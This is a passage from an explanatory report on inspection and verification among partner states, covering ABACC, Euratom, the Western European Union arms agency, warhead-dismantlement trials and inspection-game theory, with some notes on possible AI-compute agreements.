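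Washington's recent trade deals also require several countries to align with American export controls and cooperate on enforcement, according to the bureau. In December 2025 the United States and six partners, including Japan, South Korea and Britain, signed the less demanding Pax Silica declaration. It commits them in general terms to secure supply chains for AI, from minerals to chips and data centres, and to protect sensitive technology from countries of concern. The declaration contains no control list or no-undercut rule and does not provide for inspections or reports on licensing. A signatory that wanted to know whether a partner was letting chips through would have to use its own intelligence, compare customs data or ask the partner.

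## Inspection among partners: field records and trial inspections

Argentina and Brazil send inspectors into each other's nuclear plants more than a hundred times a year. The European Commission's inspectors check civil nuclear material across the European Union, and from the 1950s an agency of the Western European Union counted its members' weapons. Other states have only rehearsed inspections, using mock nuclear warheads. All of these inspections concern promises about things on a state's own territory.

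### From rivalry to inspection in South America

In the 1970s Argentina and Brazil were rivals. Both stayed outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which they considered discriminatory, and did nuclear work that international inspectors could not see. Bandarra (2025), in *"A verification cotton" between crystals*, dates Brazil's secret programme to 1979–1990. Brazil's air force studied nuclear explosives, and a test site was planned at Serra do Cachimbo in the Amazon. Argentina's effort, run by a small military circle from 1975 to 1983, was less organised.

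Outsiders proposed regional nuclear inspections long before the governments of Argentina and Brazil wanted them. In 1974, when West Germany was preparing to sell reactors to Brazil, its diplomats suggested a South American version of Euratom, but the Brazilians were not convinced. Three years later, the US congressman Paul Findley proposed that Argentina and Brazil renounce nuclear explosives and inspect each other's plants. Argentine diplomats liked the idea because it might ease foreign pressure on their programme, but Brazilian officials dismissed it as one citizen's initiative.

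Relations between Argentina and Brazil had to improve first. In 1979 the two countries and Paraguay settled a dispute over dams in the Paraná basin, and in 1982 Brazil quietly helped Argentina during the Falklands War. Both then returned to civilian rule. Presidents Raúl Alfonsín and José Sarney set up a joint nuclear commission in 1985 and later toured the enrichment plants each country had developed in secret.

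In September 1990 Sarney's successor, Fernando Collor, threw a spadeful of lime onto the Cachimbo site to mark the end of Brazil's pursuit of nuclear explosives. The following July he and Carlos Menem of Argentina signed the agreement that created ABACC, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials. The two governments had already stopped treating each other as likely enemies by the time regular inspections began, so inspections did little to start that change, though they helped it last.

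### Why the inspectors answer to a joint agency

The experts who drafted the inspection rules expected the Brazilian and Argentine nuclear commissions to inspect plants in each other's countries, an example of party-on-party inspection, in which one member inspects another without an independent body. Marco Marzo, now ABACC's secretary, recalled that the two presidents surprised the experts in December 1990 by announcing a separate organisation. Officials had realised that any anomaly could set off a quarrel between the governments.

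Suppose Argentine inspectors could not find a drum of uranium at a Brazilian plant. Under the original plan, Argentina would have had to accuse Brazil or say nothing. Under ABACC, the inspectors report to a secretariat of six Argentines and six Brazilians, which can order a recount before either foreign ministry is involved. A commission with two members from each country supervises the secretariat.

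Argentines still inspect Brazilian plants and Brazilians inspect Argentine ones, a feature the founders kept from the original plan. The inspectors work in their own country's nuclear industry, and ABACC calls them in for particular missions. An engineer who knows an enrichment plant at home is well placed to notice an odd pipe in the other country's plant, and it is in their country's interest to report it. But inspectors and their hosts belong to the same small profession and may later swap roles, which gives the inspectors a reason to be lenient.

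The IAEA guards against such leniency. The two countries, ABACC and the IAEA signed a four-way safeguards agreement in December 1991, and it took effect in March 1994. The agreement covers all nuclear material in both countries, so it met the condition of supply that the Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted in 1992. According to Marzo, IAEA inspectors doubted at first that ABACC could do technical work, and it took three years to persuade them. One Brazilian safeguards expert compared ABACC to cotton between crystals, because it kept the two countries from knocking against each other or against the IAEA.

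The two agencies now make most of their inspections together and share cameras and measuring equipment. This saves money and spares operators duplicate visits, but a faulty shared camera can leave both agencies without a record.

### ABACC's inspection record

Figures from ABACC's *Annual Report 2004* (2004) and ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) show how the work changed over twenty years.

| | 2004 | 2024 |
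|---|---|---|
| Checks of a plant's yearly stocktaking | 53 | 48 |
| Interim and short-notice inspections | 46 | 47 |
| Unannounced inspections | 4 | 17 |
| Total inspections | 103 | 112 |
| Inspector-days in the field | 401 | 543 |

The biggest change is the rise in unannounced inspections, which give an operator less time to hide anything. Fifteen of the 17 in 2024 took place in Brazil. Brazil also took up 387 of that year's inspector-days, although Argentina has twice as many facilities. The main reason was the transfer of spent fuel from the Angra 2 reactor to dry storage, which kept inspectors at the site almost continuously from April to September. (The report puts the resulting increase in inspection effort at nearly 40 per cent in one passage and 60 per cent in another.)

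Inspectors made 1,581 measurements with portable instruments in 2024, applied 1,265 seals and audited facilities' books 95 times. They also took 56 environmental samples. Enrichment leaves microscopic uranium particles on surfaces, and a laboratory can tell from them whether a plant has enriched uranium further than it declared. In 2025 ABACC carried out 119 inspections and had 75 facilities under safeguards. Marzo (2025) reported more than 3,500 inspections since the agency was founded, more than 350 of them unannounced.

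In his introduction to the 2024 report, Marzo writes that both countries complied with all the terms of their agreement. But the summary reports only "no evidence of non-compliance", which is the most that inspections can establish.

Thirty years without a reported diversion could mean that both countries behaved well, that the inspections were too weak to detect a diversion, or that neither country was much tempted. Temptation seems to have been low, since both governments gave up nuclear explosives before the first inspection. The joint work with the IAEA makes gross incompetence unlikely, and laboratories that analyse ABACC's samples take part in comparison tests that check their accuracy. The system has apparently never faced a determined cheat, so nobody can say how well it would catch one.

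CEBRI, a Brazilian foreign policy institute, attributes ABACC's survival to its distance from the foreign ministries, the continuity of its technical staff, equal inspection of both sides and a shared interest in avoiding an arms race. It warns that these conditions do not fully carry over even to cooperation between Brazil and Argentina on minerals, where the two countries compete for profits.

### Brazil's hidden centrifuges

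ABACC's hardest known dispute was about how much inspectors could see. In 2004 Brazil was about to open a commercial enrichment plant at Resende, near Rio de Janeiro. Its centrifuges spin uranium gas to raise the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Reactor fuel needs a few per cent uranium-235, while bombs usually need about 90 per cent.

When IAEA inspectors visited in April, Brazil kept many of the centrifuge components out of sight. According to the Arms Control Association, Brazilian officials said the machines were up to 30 per cent more efficient than earlier ones and that competitors could steal the design if inspectors saw it. The officials offered to allow tests on the uranium entering and leaving the plant, and on the surrounding area.

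The Arms Control Association's *Brazil as Litmus Test* describes persistent rumours of another motive, that Brazil was hiding technology it had obtained covertly, perhaps a German or Pakistani design. A panel that protects a trade secret would also conceal such a design. *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle* (2004), an article in *Science*, argued that the settlement would also set a precedent for Iran, and estimated that the plant could fuel several weapons a year if Brazil configured it for that purpose.

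Measuring what goes in and out of a plant reveals when an operator diverts declared uranium, because the enriched product and the waste no longer add up to the amount fed in. But an operator could also bring in undeclared uranium, enrich it and remove it without changing those figures. Inspectors therefore want to see the pipes connecting the centrifuges, because their arrangement helps determine how far the plant enriches uranium. Surprise visits leave the operator less time to rearrange them.

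ABACC agreed its own inspection plan with Brazil in September 2003 and added measures in April 2004 on the advice of outside experts. On 19 October 2004, Brazil let the IAEA see pipes and valves but kept other parts behind panels. In November the two agencies tested and accepted a way of checking the first group of centrifuges against its declared design using photographs instead of seeing the machines directly. The Arms Control Association's *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement* (2005) quotes the IAEA's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, as saying that the arrangement would allow "credible inspections" while protecting commercial secrets.

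The arrangement at Resende was a form of managed access, in which inspectors confirmed a fact while the host protected unrelated secrets. It worked because the agencies only had to find out whether the plant matched its declared design and where its uranium went, and they could do both without knowing why the centrifuges were so efficient. Their agreement shows that they were satisfied with the evidence, but not that the rumours about the centrifuges' origin were false. ABACC and the IAEA have since trained inspectors together at Resende.

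### Euratom and one plant's uranium

Euratom's members gave up more control than Argentina and Brazil did. Anne-Friederike Mildenstein, a European Commission legal officer, explains in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 114* (2026) that members transferred their sovereign rights over safeguards to the Commission. The Commission's inspectors began work in 1960 and deal directly with the companies that hold nuclear material.

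The founders had two reasons to accept this. The United States was the largest supplier of nuclear material in the 1950s, and it insisted that buyers use its exports only for civil purposes and keep them traceable. Governments also saw inspection as a way to stop West Germany from building nuclear weapons. Inspection did not stop France from building them because the treaty, as the European Commission notes, exempts material that a member is processing for defence or has put in a military establishment. Euratom's inspectors check that civil material is used as declared.

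Each operator first describes its plant and its accounting methods, according to the UK government's *Nuclear Safeguards Bill Factsheet Euratom Safeguards Inspections*. It then sends a monthly report of every movement of nuclear material and takes inventory once a year, as EU Monitor's *Regulation 2005/302* describes. The European Commission (2025) replaced that regulation in July 2025 to update the reporting rules.

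The yearly stocktaking produces a material balance. Suppose a plant makes reactor fuel from uranium containing 4 per cent uranium-235. The figures below are invented.

| Entry | Uranium (kg) | Standard error of measurement (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Stock on 1 January | 10,000 | 5 |
| Plus deliveries | 60,000 | 30 |
| Minus fuel shipped to customers | 58,470 | 25 |
| Minus measured waste | 300 | 5 |
| Stock that should remain | 11,230 | |
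| Stock found on 31 December | 11,200 | 5 |
| Material unaccounted for | 30 | 40 |

The plant is 30 kg short, but nobody can weigh 60 tonnes of uranium perfectly. If the measurement errors are independent, the error of the whole balance is the square root of the sum of their squares:

√(5² + 30² + 25² + 5² + 5²) = 40 kg

A shortage of 30 kg is therefore quite likely even if nobody has taken anything. Inspectors might decide to investigate any shortage above three standard errors, or 120 kg. The IAEA treats 75 kg of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium as a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone might make a bomb after further enrichment. At this plant, 1,875 kg of uranium contains that much uranium-235. A thief taking 60 kg of uranium a year would probably escape notice but would need 31 years to collect a significant quantity.

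The calculation is accurate only if the operator's figures are, so inspectors make their own measurements. Suppose the closing stock should consist of 560 cans holding 20 kg each, but the operator has emptied 94 of them to remove a significant quantity in one go. If inspectors choose 25 cans at random, they have a 99 per cent chance of picking at least one empty can. The operator could instead take about 3.3 kg from every can, but inspectors would detect that with an ordinary scale.

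Plutonium is much harder to account for because only 8 kg counts as a significant quantity. A plant that separated 8,000 kg a year and measured it to within 1 per cent would have an uncertainty of 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors at such a plant have to rely more on cameras, seals and frequent visits.

A discrepancy in the records can also have an innocent cause. Britain has run its own safeguards system since leaving Euratom. The *Safeguards annual report 2024* from ONR, the British nuclear regulator, mentions differences between the records at the Capenhurst site in north-west England and the accounting reports sent to the IAEA. ONR was still helping the IAEA to understand them. Inspectors can use such a mismatch to decide where to look, but they need to trace the individual entries before they can conclude that material has been lost.

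### How the Western European Union counted weapons

The Western European Union had difficulty checking its members' guns and missiles, although these should be easier to count than uranium. In October 1954 West Germany's future allies agreed to let it rearm and join the union. The union's members accepted limits on their weapons, and West Germany also agreed not to make certain weapons, including nuclear, biological and chemical ones. The union created the Agency for the Control of Armaments to check compliance with both the limits and the bans.

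The Western European Union (WEU) agency monitored a fixed list of weapons, according to CVCE, a research centre on European integration. For artillery, it counted only guns with a calibre above 90 millimetres. Every year it sent members a questionnaire about their weapons, production, imports, exports, foreign aid programmes and defence budgets. It then checked the answers through visits and inspections, under rules the union's council had adopted in the *Regulations on the conduct of inspections by the WEU Agency* (1956).

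In the second half of 1957, inspectors visited depots in France. According to CVCE's *Armaments control*, they reported "considerable differences" between the quantities in the French questionnaire and those in one depot's own records for 1 January. Inspectors had found the same problem at another depot, in Bourges. They asked the agency to simplify the questionnaire and send it out by 1 December each year, which suggests that they blamed the form and its timing more than French dishonesty.

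They also wanted the French to accept that these were real inspections, as the council had decided, and not "exercises". This mattered because a host can treat the findings of an exercise as practice. But when the agency visited French factories in spring 1958, it again called the visit an exercise.

The agency had particular trouble getting into private arms factories. In December 1957 the members signed a convention that would let it inspect them while protecting the owners' legal rights, but all seven had to ratify the convention before it took effect, so any one of them could block it. By March 1963, more than five years later, France and Italy still had not ratified it, according to Hansard (1963), the record of the British Parliament.

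Nuclear weapons were another gap. In 1961 Britain argued that the council had no role in using the agency to check whether members' nuclear stocks stayed within limits. Hansard records that a minister answered "No" when asked whether the agency's staff included experts in nuclear weapons and delivery systems.

According to Hansard, the agency was busier in West Germany, where it made 22 inspections in 1962, including three at missile depots and three at missile units. Inspectors could check the number and type of missiles there. Their visits were weaker evidence that no German company was working on a forbidden weapon, because the agency still lacked the powers that the convention would have given it. West Germany also had strong reasons to comply with or without inspections, since it depended on its allies for defence and had their troops on its soil.

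In its March 1971 information note, *Le contrôle des armements dans le cadre de l'Union de l'Europe occidentale*, the WEU Agency for the Control of Armaments presented itself as the only experimental laboratory for arms control techniques. Its early inspections showed that even friendly governments may count the same weapons differently, so inspectors need common definitions and a common counting date before they can recognise a breach.

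### A warhead dismantlement rehearsed in Norway

Nuclear warheads pose a problem that guns do not, because a close look at one could teach inspectors how to build it, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear-armed states to help others do that. Britain and Norway spent three years studying how a state without nuclear weapons could still check that another state had taken a warhead apart. The UK government (2010) published their joint paper on the work for that year's conference on the treaty.

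Norway and the United Kingdom held their main trial in Norway in June 2009. To avoid exposing real secrets, they swapped roles. Norway played a nuclear-armed state dismantling a weapon, and British specialists played inspectors from a state without nuclear weapons. A radioactive cobalt source stood in for the plutonium.

The trial was mainly a test of managed access. Suppose inspectors want to confirm that no second warhead is hidden in a storeroom, but the room contains secret equipment unrelated to the dismantlement. The host could cover the equipment with sheets and let them look from the doorway, let them take a radiation reading through the wall, or show that the door is too narrow for a warhead's container. The inspectors decide which of these offers, if any, would answer their question. Engineers have since proposed similar arrangements for AI data centres.

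The inspectors also have to know they are following the same object throughout. They can put a numbered seal on the container, photograph the seal and check it after every move. When the host takes the weapon apart behind closed doors, the inspectors can search the room beforehand, guard the exits and search the room again afterwards. Specialists call this a chain of custody. If it holds, the inspectors can be fairly confident that the pieces that came out of the room are from the object that went in, even though they never saw inside that object.

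### How an information barrier gives a yes or no

Inspectors can measure the radiation from a sealed container to find out what is inside. Plutonium emits gamma rays at characteristic energies, and their relative strengths reveal the mixture of isotopes. Weapons-grade plutonium has a much lower ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 than the plutonium in ordinary spent reactor fuel. But if the container holds a warhead, the full measurement could also reveal details of its design.

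An information barrier puts a computer between the detector and the inspector. Both sides agree on a test in advance, for example that the container must hold plutonium with a ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 below 0.1. The detector takes its measurement inside a closed box, and the computer compares it with the threshold. A green light comes on if the contents pass and a red one if they fail. The box stores and displays nothing else.

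The host worries that the box secretly records the measurement, and the inspectors worry that the host has rigged it to turn green every time. Britain and Norway worked together to design such a box, so that experts from both sides would understand how it worked. Another safeguard is to build several identical boxes and let the inspectors pick one at random for the measurement and another to take apart. They cannot take apart the box they used, because it may still hold secret data. But they can test it beforehand on samples that should pass and samples that should fail.

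Even an accurate green light would show only that the container holds plutonium of the right kind, not that the plutonium came from a warhead. A host could put spare plutonium in an empty casing, let the inspectors watch it being dismantled and keep the real weapon. To guard against that, inspectors need evidence of where the object came from. They could get it, for example, by choosing a warhead at random from a missile base and following it from there.

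### The four-state exercise at Honington

Sweden and the United States later joined Britain and Norway in the Quad Nuclear Verification Partnership. Its first exercise, LETTERPRESS, took place in 2017 at Royal Air Force Honington, a former British weapons base, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA Touts Role in Multilateral Nonproliferation Program* (2017). Participants acted as hosts and inspectors in the field. Smartt's *An Overview of Chain of Custody Options for LETTERPRESS* describes the aim as a realistic, repeatable exercise using representative buildings and objects that would not reveal weapon designs. Separate groups worked on the protocol, simulation, technology and training.

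The exercise covered more of a warhead's life cycle than dismantlement alone. According to the Quad Nuclear Verification Partnership's *Statement to be delivered on behalf of the QUAD*, participants tried to maintain a chain of custody while objects were in storage and in transit, practised managed access around nuclear weapons, and used equipment to confirm that the host's declaration for the site was complete.

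Checking that a declaration is complete is much harder than checking that a declared object is what the host says it is. If a host declares ten warheads, inspectors can examine those ten fairly quickly, but to rule out an eleventh they have to search everywhere on the base where one would fit. The host is also most likely to object during this search that a locked room has nothing to do with the treaty. Even a perfect search of Honington could not have ruled out a warhead in a bunker 50 kilometres away.

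The partners said they wanted to find out where new technology or changes to the host's procedures would help. An exercise is well suited to that because participants can learn, for example, that a seal is awkward to attach in the cold or that a search takes two days instead of one. When the partners delivered their statement, they were still preparing an evaluation from the comments of players and planners. Such comments are good evidence of whether procedures are practical, but weaker evidence of whether they would detect cheating.

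Governments also have reasons to want these trials to look successful. *The Disarmament Laboratory* (2019), a study from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, observes that the research has become an important part of British disarmament diplomacy. Britain can point to it when other states complain that the nuclear powers are disarming too slowly.

Organisers can make a trial harder by telling the hosts to hide something. The inspectors' success rate would then show how well they cope with the tricks the organisers thought of. But a government that had decided to keep a real warhead would have years to prepare, a state's resources and a weapon to lose, none of which a player hiding a mock warhead has.

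## Theory and comparisons across treaties

Inspections can deter cheating without catching every violation. A government that expects to lose much more by being caught than it would gain by cheating has a reason to comply, even if it would probably get away with it. Mathematicians study this reasoning with inspection games. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes these as models of an inspector and a party that may have an interest in breaking its obligations. The US arms control agency commissioned the first serious work on them in the early 1960s.

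### When inspection deters cheating

Suppose a government gains G if it cheats and nobody notices, and loses L if inspectors catch it. If the chance of detection is p, it can expect (1 − p)G − pL from cheating. That is less than nothing, and so worse than complying, when

p > G / (G + L)

Avenhaus's *Applications of Inspection Games* (2004) derives the same condition and applies this kind of reasoning to bus and train tickets. Suppose a ticket costs €3 and the fine for travelling without one is €60. A fare-dodger saves €3 if unchecked and pays €57 more than an honest passenger if checked. Inspectors therefore have to check more than one passenger in 20 for fare-dodging to lose money on average.

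Revenue from fines is a poor measure of how well ticket inspections work, because if inspectors checked everyone, everyone would pay the fare and there would be no fines. Munich's city treasurer used this measure in 1997, complaining that ticket inspectors brought in only about half their own cost in fines. Avenhaus instead suspected that regular fare-dodgers recognised the inspectors and got away in time. Arms inspectors have the same problem if a host can predict their visits.

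A treaty usually has too few inspectors to visit every site, so the chance of catching a cheat depends on how many sites they visit. Suppose a country declares 20 sites and is breaking the rules at two of them. If inspectors pick five at random, the chance that they miss both is 15/20 × 14/19, or 55 per cent, so they have a 45 per cent chance of visiting at least one. With ten visits, that chance rises to 76 per cent.

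Whether 45 per cent is enough depends on the penalty. The table shows how many of the 20 sites inspectors would have to visit to deter a breach at two of them.

| Loss if caught | Detection must exceed | Sites to inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Three times the gain | 25% | 3 |
| Equal to the gain | 50% | 6 |
| A quarter of the gain | 80% | 11 |
| A tenth of the gain | 91% | 14 |

These figures overstate the chance of detection, because they are calculated as if inspectors at an offending site always recognise the breach. If inspectors recognise it only 60 per cent of the time, ten visits give a 51 per cent chance of detection instead of 76. A cheat can also lower the chance of detection by moving all the forbidden work to one site, which inspectors making five random visits would find only a quarter of the time.

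Nobody can measure G and L exactly for a real government, since they include military advantage and reputation as well as money. The formula is more useful for showing how weak penalties make good inspections less of a deterrent. A paper from the American defence think tank NIPP (2026) argues that Washington is usually reluctant to act on an opponent's breaches because it wants to protect the arms control process. Suppose inspectors have a 76 per cent chance of finding a breach, but their government acts on only half of what they find and otherwise lets the cheat keep the gain. The chance of punishment is then 38 per cent, which would not deter a government that stood to gain as much as it could lose. In the extreme case of Tarapur, detection was certain but there was no visible penalty.

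False alarms also weaken deterrence, because governments have less reason to comply if they may be punished anyway. If an honest government faces a false accusation with probability a and loses F when that happens, the detection rate must exceed (G + aF)/(G + L) to deter cheating. When G and L are equal and F is half as large, a 20 per cent chance of a false accusation raises the required detection rate from 50 to 55 per cent.

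Inspectors also have an incentive problem. Once they believe that a country is complying, they may prefer to skip inspections to avoid the effort and the risk of a false alarm, which gives the country a reason to cheat. Avenhaus shows that an inspector can avoid this by credibly announcing in advance how strict the checks will be, without having to reveal when or where they will take place. In *Recursive inspection games*, von Stengel (2016) studied inspectors who commit to a random schedule with a fixed number of visits. The other party obeys the rules as long as inspections remain. A treaty with an annual quota therefore deters better if inspectors save at least one visit for the end of the year.

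### Sites that are not on the list

Random sampling works only for sites that inspectors know about. If a country does the forbidden work at an undeclared twenty-first site, inspectors could visit all 20 declared sites and would not find it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction for data centres, treating the search for undeclared computing as a separate task from checking declared uses.

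Iraq hid much of its nuclear programme from the United States before the 1991 Gulf War. For years afterwards it concealed parts of that programme and most of its biological weapons programme, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel. As in the Toshiba Machine case, the information came from an insider.

Governments can also look for hidden sites with satellites, spies and trade records. To confirm what they find, they may need a challenge inspection, which a party demands outside the routine schedule because of a specific suspicion. Routine visits still help indirectly, because a government that cannot safely cheat at a declared plant has to build and supply a secret one, which costs more and involves more people who might talk.

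### Reassuring one side without endangering the other

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that rivals often refuse inspections, even when these could deter cheating, because inspectors learn more than whether a country is complying. Inspectors who visit a base to confirm that it holds no banned missiles may also learn how to attack it. An agreement therefore has to give the inspecting side enough information to detect cheating, but not so much that it would rather exploit that information than keep the agreement.

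In the 20-site example, suppose the inspecting country needs six visits to deter cheating. If the host believes that more than four would expose its air defences to attack, no number of visits satisfies both sides. If the host could safely allow eight, the two countries could agree on six, seven or eight.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, rivals could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat, if inspections revealed only whether the host was complying. The host could allow enough access for inspectors to notice cheating at once, and the other side would then be no worse placed to respond than if there had been no agreement. This result depends on the other side responding, and NIPP doubts that it would.

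Iraq is their starkest case. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, especially at presidential palaces and at the office that protected Saddam. Inspectors needed to see the palaces because they were large enough to hide weapons work. But Saddam lived in them, the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Much of Iraq's obstruction was meant to keep Saddam alive and in power, but American officials took it as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons.

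Coe and Vaynman also claim that the 2003 war would have been avoided without this trade-off. This claim goes beyond their evidence because it assumes that proof of disarmament would have satisfied a government that was also trying to remove Saddam.

Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could keep count without inspections. Aircraft were harder to monitor because a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) describe the resulting dilemma for states that want to restrain military competition without giving up valuable civilian uses of the same technology. Banning civil aviation would have made a secret air force much easier to spot, but few governments would have accepted the loss of civilian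 flights.

Britain resisted inspections on land and in the air partly because its stocks of war material were dangerously low. The First Lord of the Admiralty worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard" to France as well as Germany. Britain had promised to defend France against a German attack, and inspections might have shown the French that the promise was worth little. Like-minded states may therefore have military secrets to keep from one another, even if they do not fear attack. They also have commercial secrets, which Brazil protected by putting panels around its centrifuges.

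The 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles shows how negotiators can ease the conflict between inspection and secrecy. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its most sensitive factories. The two sides settled for continuous access to one production site, with a sensor that could recognise a banned missile leaving the plant without revealing the design of permitted ones. Thirty American inspectors lived beside the Soviet factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years, watching every truck that left (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026, *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*). Negotiators accepted that these limited checks would miss some violations.

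Coe and Vaynman suggest that agreement is easier when a trusted third party can inspect and report only whether the host complied, when satellites and other sensors can replace some visits, and when societies are open and so have less to hide. Better sensors may not always help, though. *When the world's at stake*, a War on the Rocks essay on AI agreements, points out that improved analysis helps inspectors detect breaches but also lets them infer more about unrelated secrets.

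The historical evidence for the theory is good but selective. Coe and Vaynman found documents in which officials weighed this trade-off in three very different settings. The arms races in those settings account for about 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. The governments involved had many other reasons to arm, so this figure does not measure how much of the spending fear of inspectors caused.

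### Why states break their promises

The deterrence formula treats a breach as a calculated choice. Chayes and Chayes (1993) argue in *On Compliance* that governments seldom break treaties this way. In their view, breaches more often result from unclear wording, a lack of staff or expertise, or the time it takes to change an economy or a bureaucracy.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, for example, required the United States and the Soviet Union to place new early-warning radars along the edge of their territory. The Soviet Union built some as far as 400 kilometres from the border, which was arguably close enough, and the United States did not react. The Soviet Union then built one at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border. The United States protested for years and made progress on future agreements depend on resolving the dispute. The Soviet government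 eventually admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar. The treaty remained in force throughout.

Chayes and Chayes cite this as evidence that a treaty can survive a serious breach. They compare treaties with speed limits, which work reasonably well even though many drivers go slightly too fast. But the Krasnoyarsk case suggests that a party may use an unclear rule to test how much its partners will tolerate. The Soviet Union removed the radar only after sustained pressure.

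Their evidence on incapacity is more convincing. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, only about half the members had fully reported their use of those chemicals, as the treaty required. An expert group found that most of the others were developing countries that could not collect the figures without help, so fining them would not have produced better statistics. Even rich countries struggled with export controls. Iraq's nuclear programme, for example, bought from suppliers in the United States and West Germany.

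Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that states usually comply with treaties but doubt that this tells us much. States choose their own treaties, and may comply because they promised little beyond what they were going to do anyway. The paper illustrates this with a school board member who supports cutting orchestra rehearsals. She counts the mistakes at concerts, finds as few as in a district that still rehearses, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. She overlooks the possibility that the orchestras that don't rehearse now play easier music.

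Downs and colleagues define an agreement's depth as the change it requires. In their model of a trade agreement, two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent and can punish cheating by raising tariffs again. Threatening two rounds of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5 per cent cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. The numbers depend on the assumed payoffs, but the pattern follows from the deterrence formula. A more demanding promise usually makes cheating more profitable, so it needs a higher chance of detection, a heavier penalty or both.

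Cold War arms control gives some support to the argument by Downs and colleagues that ambitious agreements need penalties. The second Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty (SALT II), signed in 1979, required cuts in missile launchers and bombers but allowed the number of missiles with several independently aimed warheads to rise by 40 per cent. The total number of nuclear weapons, including cruise missiles on bombers, could grow by 50 to 70 per cent. START I, signed in 1991, looks like a counterexample because it cut warheads by about 40 per cent without any formal penalties. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet system was collapsing, so nobody knows how many weapons it would otherwise have kept. That is a fair point, but it makes their theory hard to test, because they could use the same kind of reply to explain away almost any ambitious agreement that succeeded without penalties.

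They also point to the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, an unusually ambitious agreement with many violations. The American aircraft carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* were closer to 36,000 tons than the permitted 33,000, and the Japanese cruiser *Atago* exceeded its announced size by 20 per cent. Their most dramatic example, the huge battleship *Yamato*, is a poor one because Japan began building it in 1937, after the treaty had expired. Coe and Vaynman count the naval treaties as a success for monitoring without inspections. Both accounts are reasonable, since spies could count large ships much more easily than they could determine their tonnage.

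Oil tanker regulation shows how clearer rules and penalties can work together. From 1954 to 1978, governments limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, but tankers released at least three times the legal amount. Governments then required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, to keep it from mixing with oil. Port officials could check for these tanks and detain a ship that lacked the right certificate. Detention cost the operator about $20,000 a day. Almost all tankers complied with the equipment rule, although the new tanks reduced their cargo space. The effects of the penalty and the simpler check are hard to separate, and each probably depended on the other.

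### Help or penalties within a like-minded group

If Chayes and Chayes are right, a like-minded group should start by clarifying its rules and helping weaker members apply them. Audits of the supplier groups give this view some support. The State Department and the Australia Group's secretariat disagreed about which refusals members had to report, and a clearer rule could have settled the disagreement. Argentina may also have lacked dual-use controls because it didn't have the capacity to introduce them, though it could equally have had little interest in doing so. The Tarapur case fits their explanation less well, because nearly all of Russia's partners rejected its reading of the rule.

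Downs and colleagues would ask how much a member gives up by keeping its promise. Consulting a partner before approving a sale takes only a telephone call, so a good record of consultation would be weak evidence that members would give up a valuable sale. CoCom required more of its members, because a veto could lose a member's firm a contract, and members sometimes withheld difficult cases.

Downs and colleagues also suggest a reason to keep some groups small. If a group excludes states that would often need to break the rules, the remaining members can set stricter rules and enforce them. This supports choosing members carefully, but it does not show that allies will punish one another. Allies need each other for many other purposes, and retaliation puts that cooperation at risk, as the Reagan administration argued in the Toshiba case.

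The two schools partly agree on remedies. Chayes and Chayes want more openness, and Downs and colleagues agree that it helps, provided cheats have something to fear from being caught. A like-minded group can begin with advice and assistance, but it needs a further step for a member that understands the rule, can follow it and still refuses.

### Who inspects whom in 31 agreements

Case studies cannot show which arrangements are typical. In 2026 several teams looked for patterns in a database of arms control agreements kept by the Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament at Uppsala University in Sweden. Wan, Tefera and colleagues, in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, counted 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40 per cent had no oversight. States made 17 agreements with verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. New START, which limited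 American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

*Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, examines 31 agreements that provide for verification. These contain 99 separate mechanisms, each a particular right or procedure for checking compliance.

| Who inspects | Agreements between two parties | Agreements among more |
|---|---|---|
| One party inspects another | 58 of 61 | 53% |
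| An independent body | 3 of 61 | 47% |

Just over half of the independent inspectors in the larger agreements came from bodies the treaty created, and the rest came from existing organisations. Between two states, the preference for inspecting each other makes sense because each can respond in kind. Dozens of states cannot all send teams to each other's bases. Two countries can still choose a common body, as with ABACC, whose inspectors answer to a joint secretariat.

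Independent bodies have a larger role when someone suspects cheating. They are responsible for 9 of the 13 challenge verifications in the data, but only 21 of all 99 mechanisms. Chennery and colleagues infer that institutional credibility matters in confrontations, which is plausible because an accusation from a rival is easier to dismiss. But the larger treaties contain most of the independent bodies, so the pattern may partly reflect the kind of treaty that includes challenge procedures. The figures also count provisions in agreements, not how often anyone used them or whether they worked.

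### Scoring how strict a treaty is

*Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, scores the same 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on the intensity of their verification. The score combines six features: the number of verification mechanisms, the depth of inspectors' access, whether inspectors are independent, whether inspections happen automatically, provisions for monitoring by satellite and other national means, and how many stages of a weapon's life the checks cover.

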